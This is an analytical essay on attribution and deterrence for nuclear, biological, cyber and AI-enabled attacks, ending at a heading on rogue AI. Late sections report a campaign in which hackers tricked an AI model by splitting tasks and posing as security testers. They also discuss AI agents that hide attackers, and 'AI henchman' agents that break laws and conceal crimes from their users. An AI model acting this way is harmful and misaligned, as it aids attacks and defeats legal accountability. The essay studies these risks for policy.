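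### What intercepted material and debris reveal

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear materials, devices, and the debris and signals from an explosion to determine their origin and history. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) describes how the United States does this. It is the public summary of an assessment that Congress ordered.

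When police seize smuggled nuclear material, laboratories can measure its impurities and its mix of isotopes, which are different forms of the same element. Both depend on where the material was mined, which reactor or enrichment plant it went through, and how it was processed afterward. Investigators can learn more from an intact device because they can also study its design. After an explosion, they have to reconstruct the design from the debris and measurements of the blast.

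Investigators first have to collect the debris. ExchangeMonitor (2025) describes a January 2025 exercise around Schenectady, New York, involving the FBI, the Army, the Air Force and the National Nuclear Security Administration. Their joint task force is responsible for gathering samples near a nuclear explosion and taking them to military laboratories. Poor samples weaken every later step, and some radioactive substances decay so quickly that only early measurements can detect them.

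To identify the country a sample came from, analysts have to compare their measurements with a library of known samples, or with predictions of what a particular production process would leave behind. If the true source is missing from the library, they may be able to rule out other countries without finding the right one. The National Academies consider a complete worldwide collection impossible but also unnecessary, because a better understanding of production processes can fill some of the gaps. American agencies also kept their data in separate databases with different levels of secrecy, which was a more avoidable problem. Several people assured the National Academies committee that the agencies would share data in an emergency, but the committee thought it a mistake to rely on that without practice.

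Some results would be available within hours, but others would take much longer, and a president might want to decide how to respond before they arrive. In its practice exercises, the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group asks laboratories to report on seized material after 24 hours, one week and two months.

### How good American nuclear forensics is

The 2021 assessment found that American capabilities had improved considerably until the end of 2016. Two agencies then cut their funding in 2017 and 2018 as the government shifted its attention from terrorism to rivalry with other powers. The committee judged that the program had too few resources in most areas and warned that its capabilities would weaken without steady support. Only a few people in the program could explain what a working system should look like and how its parts should fit together.

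The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $83.3 million for the main forensics program, up from $62.9 million, partly to speed up attribution. It also proposes cutting research on future forensic methods from $37.8 million to $30 million. Combined funding would rise by about 13 percent, though funding is only a rough guide to how well investigators would perform after a real explosion.

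Laboratory work is only part of attribution. The committee did not assess police investigation or intelligence gathering, but acknowledged that they might be at least as important as forensics. The best-known argument that a nuclear attack would be traceable depends mainly on police and intelligence work.

### Could a state hand over a bomb anonymously?

Many American officials feared that a hostile state would secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. This fear helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argued that such a state could not expect to stay anonymous.

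They argue that a leader who did not care about retaliation could attack directly, without entrusting the bomb to terrorists he does not fully control. Using terrorists makes sense only if he fears retaliation and thinks they will help him avoid it. The plan therefore depends on a low chance that he will be identified.

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press looked at a decade of ordinary terrorist attacks in the Global Terrorism Database. Investigators traced deadlier attacks more often:

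| Attacks | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| Killed 0 to 4 people | 40% |
| Killed more than 100 people | 73% |
| Killed 10 or more people in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

The first two figures come from a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). Lieber and Press attribute the pattern to governments spending more on finding the culprits when more people have died. A nuclear attack would lead to the largest investigation in history.

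Once investigators have identified the group, the next step is to identify its sponsor. A leader staking his country's survival on a group's silence would choose one he had worked with for years, which would make him an obvious suspect. In *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, an International Security policy brief, Lieber and Press write that Pakistan, for example, would hardly trust Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. Most terrorist groups had only one or two state sponsors. Of the states that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

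They concluded that giving terrorists a bomb would be as suicidal as using it directly. They also criticized American officials for complaining in public about gaps in nuclear forensics, because this might persuade an enemy that he could get away with an attack. But officials who want more money from Congress cannot easily explain what is missing without enemies hearing it too.

### How much the 97 percent figure proves

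The figure comes from 37 attacks, of which investigators traced 36. Even if a nuclear attack were just like these, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 86 percent to nearly 100 percent.

A more serious difficulty is that terrorist groups often claim their attacks. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a blog post by Lieber and Press, asked how many attributions depended on such admissions. If groups had claimed 30 of the 37 attacks, for example, investigators would have solved six of the seven unclaimed ones. That is still 86 percent, but seven cases are far too few to show what would happen after an attack whose planners wanted to stay hidden. Press pointed out in an earlier reply that the United States had firmly attributed September 11 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed it. Intelligence succeeded there without a confession, but al-Qaeda was already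 a known enemy and had not gone to great lengths to hide its involvement.

The data also measure only whether investigators found the group, not whether they found a secret sponsor. The short list of plausible sponsors helps investigators identify the sponsor, but that list can change. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) noted that Iran was producing highly enriched uranium that might be usable in weapons. If there were a second plausible supplier, investigators could conclude less from the list and would need to rely more on physical evidence.

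Lieber and Press's conclusion that deliberate transfers are unlikely would hold even if the chance of identification were much lower than 97 percent. Suppose an attack would be worth 400 to a leader before retaliation, and he would lose 4,000 if his enemy retaliated. If he expects retaliation with probability 0.8 once he has been identified, any chance of identification above 12.5 percent is enough to deter him (0.125 × 0.8 × 4,000 = 400). Even if investigators had only a 70 percent chance of tracing the group to its sponsor, the overall chance of identifying the sponsor would be about 68 percent (0.97 × 0.7), well above that threshold.

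The claim that a government would retaliate is harder to defend, because it might hesitate to destroy a country on circumstantial evidence. Lieber and Press think it would not hesitate much. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes their hypothetical case in which Hezbollah bombs Israel with weapons that Israel suspects came from Iran. They doubt that Israel's leaders would hold back out of humanity or "lingering doubts about sponsorship."

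A threat to retaliate on suspicion alone is more believable but also more dangerous, since Iran might be punished for a bomb it did not supply. A state that expects blame whatever it does also gains less by restraint, as in the model of imperfect attribution. A short list of suspects can also lead investigators to blame the wrong state. It helps them only if the guilty state is on it, and an apocalyptic group could use a bomb from elsewhere to frame a state on the list.

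### When the material was stolen

A laboratory might prove that a bomb's plutonium came from a particular country without showing that the country's government had given it away. The 2024 National Academies report lists three ways for terrorists to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one: a state helps them, a state's controls fail, or a state collapses. Lieber and Press's argument covers only the case in which a state helps them.

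The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts their conclusion about deliberate transfers but finds it rather obvious and considers theft of fissile material a more realistic danger. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* counts nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. Some of these states would never sponsor an attack but might still lose material. In *Article Review 25* (2013), Leah adds that a supplier might be an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad.

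The possibility of theft also gives a guilty government an excuse. A reader suggested to Press that a state with divided security services might arrange an attack and then blame a small, expendable part of them. Press replied by imagining an Iranian official who proposes this to the supreme leader, promising that America and Israel will be merciful once they hear that a rogue commander stole the bombs. Press joked that the leader would hang the official. The point is fair, because few rulers would plan an attack if their lives depended on an enemy believing that story. But the same reasoning implies that an enemy might also disbelieve a government that was telling the truth about a theft.

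### Holding states responsible for leaks

One proposal would hold states responsible for any weapon or material that leaks from them, so that a leak would be no excuse. According to Leah, the political scientist Graham Allison asked in 2008 whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to answer for stolen ones. Governments have mostly made narrower threats. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material. Earlier that year, French President Jacques Chirac warned that France's response to leaders who used terrorist methods against it might be conventional or "of a different kind."

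Punishing negligence is harder to justify than punishing a deliberate attack, and it may also work less well. A careless government is deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely theft, so a threat has to be very large to change its decision. Suppose better security would cost a government 10 units and lower the chance of a theft leading to an attack from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If investigators had an even chance of tracing the material, the spending would be worthwhile only if the government expected a punishment of more than 1,333 units (0.015 × 0.5 × 1,333 ≈ 10). Few people would believe that the United States would inflict such a loss on Russia over a bad lock or a bribed guard, and if it did, most of the victims would have had nothing to do with the theft.

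The threat of punishment might also discourage a government from reporting a theft while there was still time to recover the material. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of happening if the government keeps quiet and a 5 percent chance if it reports the theft. Punishment after an attack would be a loss of 1,000 to the government, and the embarrassment of reporting would be a loss of 60. If the government keeps quiet, it has an even chance of escaping blame for an attack, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100. If it reports the theft, it is certain to be blamed for an attack, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 + 60 = 110, and it therefore keeps quiet. If the United States promised not to punish governments that reported thefts promptly, the loss from reporting would be only 60, and the government would report the theft.

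A better rule would reserve the harshest threats for deliberate transfers, impose lesser penalties for ignoring security standards, and protect governments that give prompt warning of a theft. But a government that had secretly supplied a bomb could falsely report it stolen, so investigators would need intelligence and police work to judge whether the warning was honest.

### Deterring the supplier of an indifferent attacker

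The 2024 National Academies report did not predict an imminent terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon, but said that the number of groups interested in nuclear or radiological attacks was probably growing. According to the report, the near-certainty of being traced should deter some of these groups, but others seek retaliation in order to start a wider war or fulfil a prophecy. The report includes Islamic State among the latter, although the group's retreat from Dabiq suggests that its interest in a final battle was limited.

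Better forensics could deter the state that a group of this kind depends on for a bomb, even though the group itself would not be frightened. In the example above, the supplying state would lose 4,000 from retaliation, however little the bombers minded dying.

The threat of retaliation deters a supplier only if he believes he would be traced. *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, published in The National Interest, quotes a 2018 US strategy that makes quick and accurate attribution a requirement for deterring those who support terrorists with such weapons. The article recommends advertising US capabilities abroad and winning international trust in the science. Neither step would deter a thief who shares the bombers' aims, so guarding the material is still the main defense against theft.

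### Biological attacks that look natural

A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a biological attack may look like an ordinary outbreak, so investigators first have to find out whether there was an attack. People fall ill days after exposure, often in different places, and by then the attacker may have left.

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, making 751 people ill. Health officials found no evidence of a deliberate attack and thought that restaurant workers had probably spread the infection. The attack was discovered about a year later, after the guru publicly accused members of his own group and the police investigated, and it might have gone undetected without his accusation.

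Pathogens also have many more possible sources than nuclear weapons, which only a few states possess. Many occur in nature, and laboratories in many countries keep samples. They can multiply, so a thief may need only a small amount that nobody would miss. Even an enormous investigation may not identify the source. American intelligence agencies disagreed for years about whether COVID-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, although they agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

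### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The attack was easier to trace than most biological attacks, because the enclosed notes showed that it was deliberate and investigators had the envelopes and the powder. The FBI still took nearly seven years to name the man it considered responsible.

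Because the notes praised Allah, condemned America and Israel, and came so soon after September 11, many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. But the anthrax belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain and tested them for four genetic mutations found in the mailed anthrax. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced them to a single flask at the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

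The flask was in the care of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had helped the FBI with the case. More than 100 people might have had access to it or to samples from it. Investigators singled out Ivins using other evidence, including his late nights in the laboratory before the mailings. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. It had earlier called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest." Hatfill was innocent, and the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

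In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that science alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office criticized the FBI's statistical methods. Neither body cleared Ivins or examined the whole criminal case, but no court tested the evidence against him.

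As with stolen nuclear material, matching a powder to its source flask does not show who took it. The delay also had a benefit, because the evidence eventually pointed to an American laboratory, and a government that had retaliated in the first few weeks might have attacked an innocent foreign country.

### Tracing engineered DNA

If someone altered a pathogen's genes, the changes might give investigators another clue to its source. Genetic engineers can achieve the same result in many ways, and a laboratory tends to reuse components and methods. Software can learn these patterns from DNA sequences whose makers are known, then rank the likely makers of a new sequence.

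Most tests have used plasmids, small loops of DNA that researchers design and share through a public repository. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) ranked the right laboratory first 48 percent of the time. Alley and colleagues (2020) raised this to 70 percent in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a public contest held later in 2020, in which the best entries chose among roughly 1,300 laboratories and ranked the right one first about 82 percent of the time and in their top ten about 95 percent of the time.

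Narrowing 1,300 suspects to ten would be very useful to detectives. But 82 percent accuracy on shared plasmids does not mean a laboratory named after an attack is 82 percent likely to be guilty. The researchers in these tests were not trying to hide, and the software had already seen other work from the same laboratories. It could not identify a secret laboratory missing from its library, and an attacker might copy another group's style, as the Olympic hackers copied North Korea's. An unaltered natural pathogen would contain no engineering to recognize. Even a correct match would lead only to the laboratory that designed the DNA, which may have shared it with hundreds of others.

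## Cyberattacks and the dispute over whether they can be deterred

Governments and security companies regularly trace computer intrusions, whereas no investigator has ever had to trace a terrorist's nuclear bomb. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye notes that the Pentagon alone reports more than ten million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial. There is therefore a long record of what attackers do when they can hide. Researchers still disagree about whether threats deter such attackers, partly because they have different kinds of attack in mind.

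### How investigators trace an intrusion

Rid and Buchanan divide the work of attributing a cyberattack into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. Other analysts combine these findings with intelligence and political knowledge to work out what kind of operation it was. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. The answers become less certain at each level, because computer records can show how a program entered a network but rarely reveal a motive.

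Much of the evidence about who carried out a cyberattack comes from the intruders' habits. They reuse servers and software to save effort, which can link one break-in to another. Researchers concluded that the same people had written Stuxnet and a later spying program called Duqu, because the two shared code that few others could have had. Working hours can also suggest where intruders are based. When American prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, they pointed out that the hackers had switched off their control system overnight, at weekends and during lunch, Shanghai time.

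Hackers also make mistakes that can identify them. A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to turn on the software that hid his internet address before joining a chat that the FBI was watching. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked the username "cpyy" to a man who had posted photographs of his office online. Details in the photographs led to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

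An attacker can fake working hours or plant misleading words in the code, but governments can also draw on evidence from outside the hacked computers. After intruders broke into American military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators searched old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. The difficulty of an attack can also narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers would have had to test it on the type of centrifuge Iran used, which few governments could do.

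Confidence in attribution has grown since the 2000s because governments invested in it and security companies began competing to publish detailed reports that others could check and extend. Investigators also came to recognize hacking groups that reused their methods across operations. Egloff and Smeets write that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

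That record probably makes investigators look better than they are. It leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, and Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence came from attackers' carelessness. Early judgments can also be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, but Nye writes that in 2015 the Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

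Even when a government correctly identifies an attacker, it may not know enough to act. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that cyberattacks work indirectly and in several stages, which makes it hard to judge how much of the harm to blame on the attacker. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a small power cut, which could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much worse, or an accident during spying. A government that cannot tell which it was may not retaliate, and an attacker who expects this doubt has less reason to fear retaliation.

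### Lindsay on serious and minor attacks

In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that deterrence "works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." Victims of a minor theft will spend little on finding the thief, and punishing him may cost more than he took. After a devastating attack, a government would use all its intelligence agencies and be much more willing to retaliate. An ambitious attacker also has more chances to give himself away, because he has to break into complicated systems and stay hidden for longer.

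In the decision rule, the chance of identification (*a*) and the chance that retaliation follows (*r*) therefore both rise with the damage. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the attacker would lose 200 from retaliation in every case, and the first column already allows for his costs and the chance of failure.

| Attack | Value before retaliation | *a* | *r* | Value after expected retaliation |
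|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Large spying operation | 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Blackout across a region | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −44 |

The attacker steals and spies but leaves the power grid alone. This result holds only if the expected punishment rises faster than his gain. If a blackout were worth 200 to him, as it might be at the start of a war, he would still gain 56 after expected retaliation, so he would cause it.

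### Nye's four means of restraint

Nye accepts that anonymity weakens deterrence by punishment but thinks other means of restraint remain. His four means are punishment, denial, "entanglement" and norms. Some theorists would count only the first two as deterrence, and Nye regards this as mainly a question of words.

Denial works even when nobody has identified the attacker. Good basic security stops most unskilled intruders and makes attacks harder for the rest, though a major intelligence agency will still get through most defenses. Nye also mentions that a victim can punish an unidentified attacker by publishing the attacker's code. Everyone can then repair the flaws it exploits, which may make an expensive weapon worthless.

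Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker because he depends on the victim. In 2009, for example, Chinese military officers wanted their government to sell dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank objected that the sale would be very costly for China, and the government agreed with the bank. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would likewise damage both economies. In the decision rule, entanglement lowers G, the value of success, so it restrains even an attacker who is sure he won't be caught. It has little effect on North Korea, which trades little with the rest of the world.

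Norms restrain a government that would lose standing by breaking them. Nye thinks a ban on cyberweapons would be impossible to verify, because a weapon may differ from a harmless program by a single line of code. He prefers a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian power and water systems in peacetime. Such a taboo still depends on attribution, because an attack doesn't hurt a government's reputation if nobody connects the two.

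### Fischerkeller and Harknett on constant contact

*Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), by Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, rejects deterrence as the basis of American strategy. Fischerkeller (2017) summarizes the argument in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*. Deterrence tries to keep opponents apart by threatening force, but computer networks have no borders and keep everyone in continuous contact. Many attackers can hide who they are. They can also gain a strategic advantage through operations short of armed attack, which a threat to respond to armed attacks does not deter. A state that holds back will lose ground to those that keep operating. Fischerkeller and Harknett therefore recommend "persistent engagement", which means continuously finding and disrupting opponents' operations.

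The weakest part of this argument is the claim that deterrence fails because contact is continuous. Neighbors are in constant contact too, and the threat of prison still deters some of them from burglary. The argument is stronger if it means that most intrusions are too small to justify serious retaliation, but Lindsay says much the same. The real disagreement is about what to do. Lindsay's reasoning suggests tolerating some minor attacks to deter major ones, while Fischerkeller and Harknett think that the minor ones add up to a major loss.

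### What attackers have done

The three positions lead to different expectations:

| Position | Destructive attacks between major powers | Spying and lesser attacks | What would reduce lesser attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | rare, because attackers expect to be caught and punished | common | cheaper attribution and punishment |
| Nye | rare, especially between economies that depend on each other | common, but some can be discouraged | sanctions, better defenses and norms |
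| Fischerkeller and Harknett | not their main concern | common, and worse for states that hold back | continuous operations against the intruders |

Destructive attacks have been uncommon. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a paper from the Cato Institute, counts 272 major operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Spying made up 54 percent and disruption 33 percent, while only 13 percent degraded the target's systems. The worst cases on Nye's list include Stuxnet, which wrecked more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges; an attack that many blamed on Iran, which disabled some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco; and malware that cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours. None of these was an attack by one major power on another.

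Fear of retaliation is only one possible reason major powers have not launched destructive cyberattacks on each other. Such attacks are also hard to carry out, since an attacker rarely understands the whole network and cannot be sure how long the damage will last. Or major powers may have had no reason to attack each other. Russia's behavior helps distinguish these explanations. Western governments blame it for repeated destructive attacks on Ukraine, so it has both the ability and the will to carry them out, but it has not tried to black out an American city. Western sanctions after the 2022 invasion cut many of Russia's economic ties, and it still did not try to cause such a blackout. This suggests that fear of retaliation mattered more than economic ties in Russia's case, though Russia may also have seen little to gain.

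The NotPetya attack of 2017 is harder to reconcile with Lindsay's argument. Russian military hackers released the malware in Ukraine, and it spread worldwide, causing damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia within eight months, but they responded only with sanctions and, in 2020, criminal charges against six officers. Governments had identified the attacker and may have held back because the target was Ukraine, but the case shows that retaliation does not reliably increase with the damage.

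Exposure and milder punishments seem to have had some effect, usually a temporary one. After Mandiant's 2013 report on the Chinese army unit, the unit's hacking stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report. The United States indicted five officers from the unit in 2014 and threatened economic sanctions in 2015. That September President Xi Jinping agreed that China would not steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, though his government had previously rejected the distinction between commercial and other espionage. Such thefts reportedly declined, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

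In 2016 President Obama reportedly warned President Putin against interfering in the American election, and his administration sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow down. The administration called this a success for deterrence, but critics replied that Russia had already got most of what it wanted.

Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, are a different test of deterrence because they want money and have no country to defend. In May 2021 an attack by a gang called DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The gang soon said it wanted only money and did not mean to cause trouble for society. Within days it said it had lost control of its servers and was closing. This fits Lindsay's view that attackers fear going too far. But other gangs carried on, and many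 of their members live in Russia, which does not hand them over. American prosecutors have named some of them, so the difficulty is often arresting them rather than identifying them.

The record shows that punishment can work despite the difficulty of attribution, but that naming or indicting hackers is not enough to stop them. It does not show whether Lindsay or Nye better explains the lack of major attacks, because in most cases fear of punishment, economic ties and technical difficulty would all discourage an attack. Steady spying does not support Fischerkeller and Harknett's view over the other two, since all three predict it. Testing their view requires seeing what happens when a government follows their advice.

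### American policy from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 the United States reserved the right to answer a cyberattack with any necessary means, including military force, but in practice it relied mainly on defense. It changed course in 2018. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, adopted a policy of persistent action, and the Defense Department's new strategy called for "defending forward", or disrupting attacks at their source. During that year's congressional elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for a Russian company that had spread propaganda in 2016.

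An operation like this works by denial or incapacitation rather than by threat. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* adds that persistent engagement may also strengthen deterrence by raising an opponent's costs. The Cato Institute paper instead recommends restraint, warning that preemptive operations against great powers could lead to escalation. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, criticize the 2018 strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, since this could encourage attacks by other states that are easily mistaken for Chinese or Russian ones.

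The Biden administration put more weight on protecting government networks, supply chains and essential services. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett called such protection essential but not sufficient. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published in March 2026, shifted the emphasis back to offense. Its first aim is to shape adversaries' behavior through both offensive and defensive operations.

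Persistent engagement has not ended serious intrusions. In 2020, Russian spies got into several American government departments through software from SolarWinds. RUSI (2025), a British defense research institute, cites two Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, that have targeted American networks. These cases count against the hope that continuous operations would quickly reverse American losses, but nobody knows how many more intrusions there would have been without those operations.

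Volt Typhoon is especially worrying because American officials believe it was preparing to sabotage water, power and transport systems in a future crisis. China has not carried out such sabotage, which is consistent with deterrence. But this access would be most useful in a war over Taiwan, when China would gain much more from an attack and might already expect to be attacked.

In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye (2022) still considered it simplistic to say that deterrence does not work in cyberspace, and he thought the alternatives were no better. The evidence supports him insofar as no single method has solved the problem. Governments can also combine methods, for example by disrupting minor intrusions while threatening retaliation for major ones.

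### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had stepped in for only a few important decisions in each operation. The hackers had split the attacks into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security company test its clients' defenses. Claude sometimes gave them passwords that did not work, which slowed the attacks.

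Anthropic could investigate because Claude is a hosted model, meaning that every request is processed on computers the company controls. After noticing suspicious activity in mid-September, Anthropic spent ten days tracing the accounts involved. It closed them and warned the victims. Its records contained both the hackers' instructions and the results, evidence that a victim would not find on its own network.

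Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it published little of its evidence, and outside security researchers complained that they could not check the conclusion. The case shows that a developer's records can expose an attack and connect its parts. It is weaker evidence that those records can prove which government ordered the attack, because hackers can open accounts under false names and connect through other countries.

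### How AI agents could hide their users

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could remove many of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe. An agent can operate at any hour, so the timing of its activity need not reveal the attackers' working hours. It can also write new code for each target instead of reusing old tools. With fewer people involved, there are fewer who might post photographs of their office online, talk, defect or have their phones tapped.

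Some clues to the attacker's identity would remain, because somebody still has to choose the targets, provide the computers and use what the agents steal. Agents may also behave in recognizable ways, and in the 2025 campaign they made requests faster than any person could. But this behavior would point to the model rather than its user, and thousands of people may be using the same model.

AI agents could weaken one of Lindsay's two reasons for thinking that serious attacks are easier to trace. An ambitious attack used to require a large, skilled team, which narrowed the suspects and gave its members many chances to make mistakes. If a few people with good agents could do the same work, there would be more suspects and fewer mistakes. His other reason would still hold, since governments will spend far more on investigating a disaster than on a petty theft. Investigators could also use agents.

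An attacker can also avoid a developer's records by downloading an open-weight model and running it on his own computers. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) observes that such models are not far behind leading companies' models and that no country can control what others release. Suppose the attacker in the worked example has a 50 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of being identified if he uses a hosted model. With a downloaded model, the chances are 40 and 5 percent. The attack is worth −40 to him with the hosted model (50 − 10 − 80) and 22 with the downloaded one (40 − 10 − 8). The records deter him from using the better model but not from attacking. He would give up only if the downloaded model's chance of success were below 18 percent.

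### Identifiers for AI agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues discuss giving agents identifiers, much like license plates on cars. These would show a website or another agent that it was dealing with an AI system, and might include information about who was responsible for that system. The paper also considers logging what agents do. After an incident, investigators could use the identifier to find the company running the agent and ask it for the logs.

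Identifiers for AI agents would help most when users are careless rather than malicious. In 2026, for example, several companies' models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests, and victims of such break-ins need to know quickly whom to call. A determined attacker would leave the identifier off or steal someone else's, and stealing one would create a new way to frame an innocent party. Banks and power companies could refuse access to agents without a verified identifier. That would work as denial even if it never revealed who had sent the agents, but it would make it harder to use the internet privately.

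### Could confident attribution become impossible?

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, list four ways AI could make deterrence fail. One is that victims could no longer be confident about who attacked them. They suggest that AI might produce weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or pathogens that take a long time to cause illness. It might also produce enough disinformation to hide the culprit, which could add to the public doubts that already discourage retaliation.

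They present this as a possibility and offer no evidence that investigators are already losing. Some attackers also cannot stay silent, because a government that wants to force a concession has to make clear what it wants, which reveals something about who it is and what it values.

An attacker who wants only destruction has no demand to make, so he would benefit most if attribution failed. Punishment and norms would then do little to restrain him, because both depend on knowing who he is. Entanglement would not restrain him either if he had no stake in the society he was attacking. In that case, a defender would have to rely on making the attack fail.

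## What a threat against an AI system could target

An AI agent usually works for someone. If investigators can trace an attack to that person, a government can threaten them as it would any other attacker, whatever the agent itself values. If no one controls the AI system, a threat would have to influence the system itself. Even an obedient system can weaken deterrence, though, by replacing people who would have been afraid to help with an attack.

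### Replacing subordinates who fear prosecution

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out his orders, and some may refuse because they fear prison. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could remove this obstacle. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves the person it works for.

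Fear of prosecution can restrain a subordinate even when it does not restrain his superior, because the subordinate usually has less to gain. Suppose a ruler and an officer both see a 10 percent chance of a punishment they would count as a loss of 200, which is an expected loss of 20. The ruler would gain 100 from the crime, so it is worth 80 to him. The officer would gain only 5 by obeying, so obeying is worth −15 to him and he refuses. An AI in the officer's place would have no punishment to fear.

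An AI agent loyal to its user would still avoid many crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws. The agent has a reason to avoid crimes that would probably send its user to prison, so a threat against the user can restrain the agent too. But the agent could also make the user harder to convict. It would be unlikely to testify against him in a plea bargain, he might be able to erase its memory, and it might hide its crimes from him so that he could deny knowing about them.

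Lawsuits could also fail. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff acted on a forged note, and some states are immune from such suits.

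The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. Many human officials have carried out illegal orders, and those who refuse may do so out of conscience rather than fear. A ruler can also threaten his subordinates. If the officer expected to lose 20 by refusing, he would obey, because −15 is better than −20. No ruler could frighten an AI agent like this, although he might retrain or replace it. Automation could therefore make illegal orders either easier or harder to carry out, depending on how developers design the agents.

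O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. Their proposal extends ordinary agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law assumes an agent remains answerable for his own lawbreaking. A law-following agent would only need to behave reliably as if the law were binding, even if it neither feared punishment nor respected the law. Such refusal works by denial, because a ruler cannot carry out his plan if the agents he depends on won't help.

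The law could enforce this design by making developers or users liable for the harm a lawless agent does. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that liability would be enough, because violations may be hard to detect, companies may be unable to pay, and governments are often immune. They would require agents to pass a test before being used for high-stakes government work. They are less sure what to require of private companies, partly because strict licensing could restrict innovation and personal freedom.

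*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two difficulties. An action harmless when one person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it at enormous speed and scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues think there are several workable ways to handle intent but don't choose between them. A bigger problem is that a ruler planning to seize power may control the officials who run the tests. The remedy would protect people best if courts or other independent bodies could check which AI agents a government was using.

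### The Los Alamos argument about rogue AI

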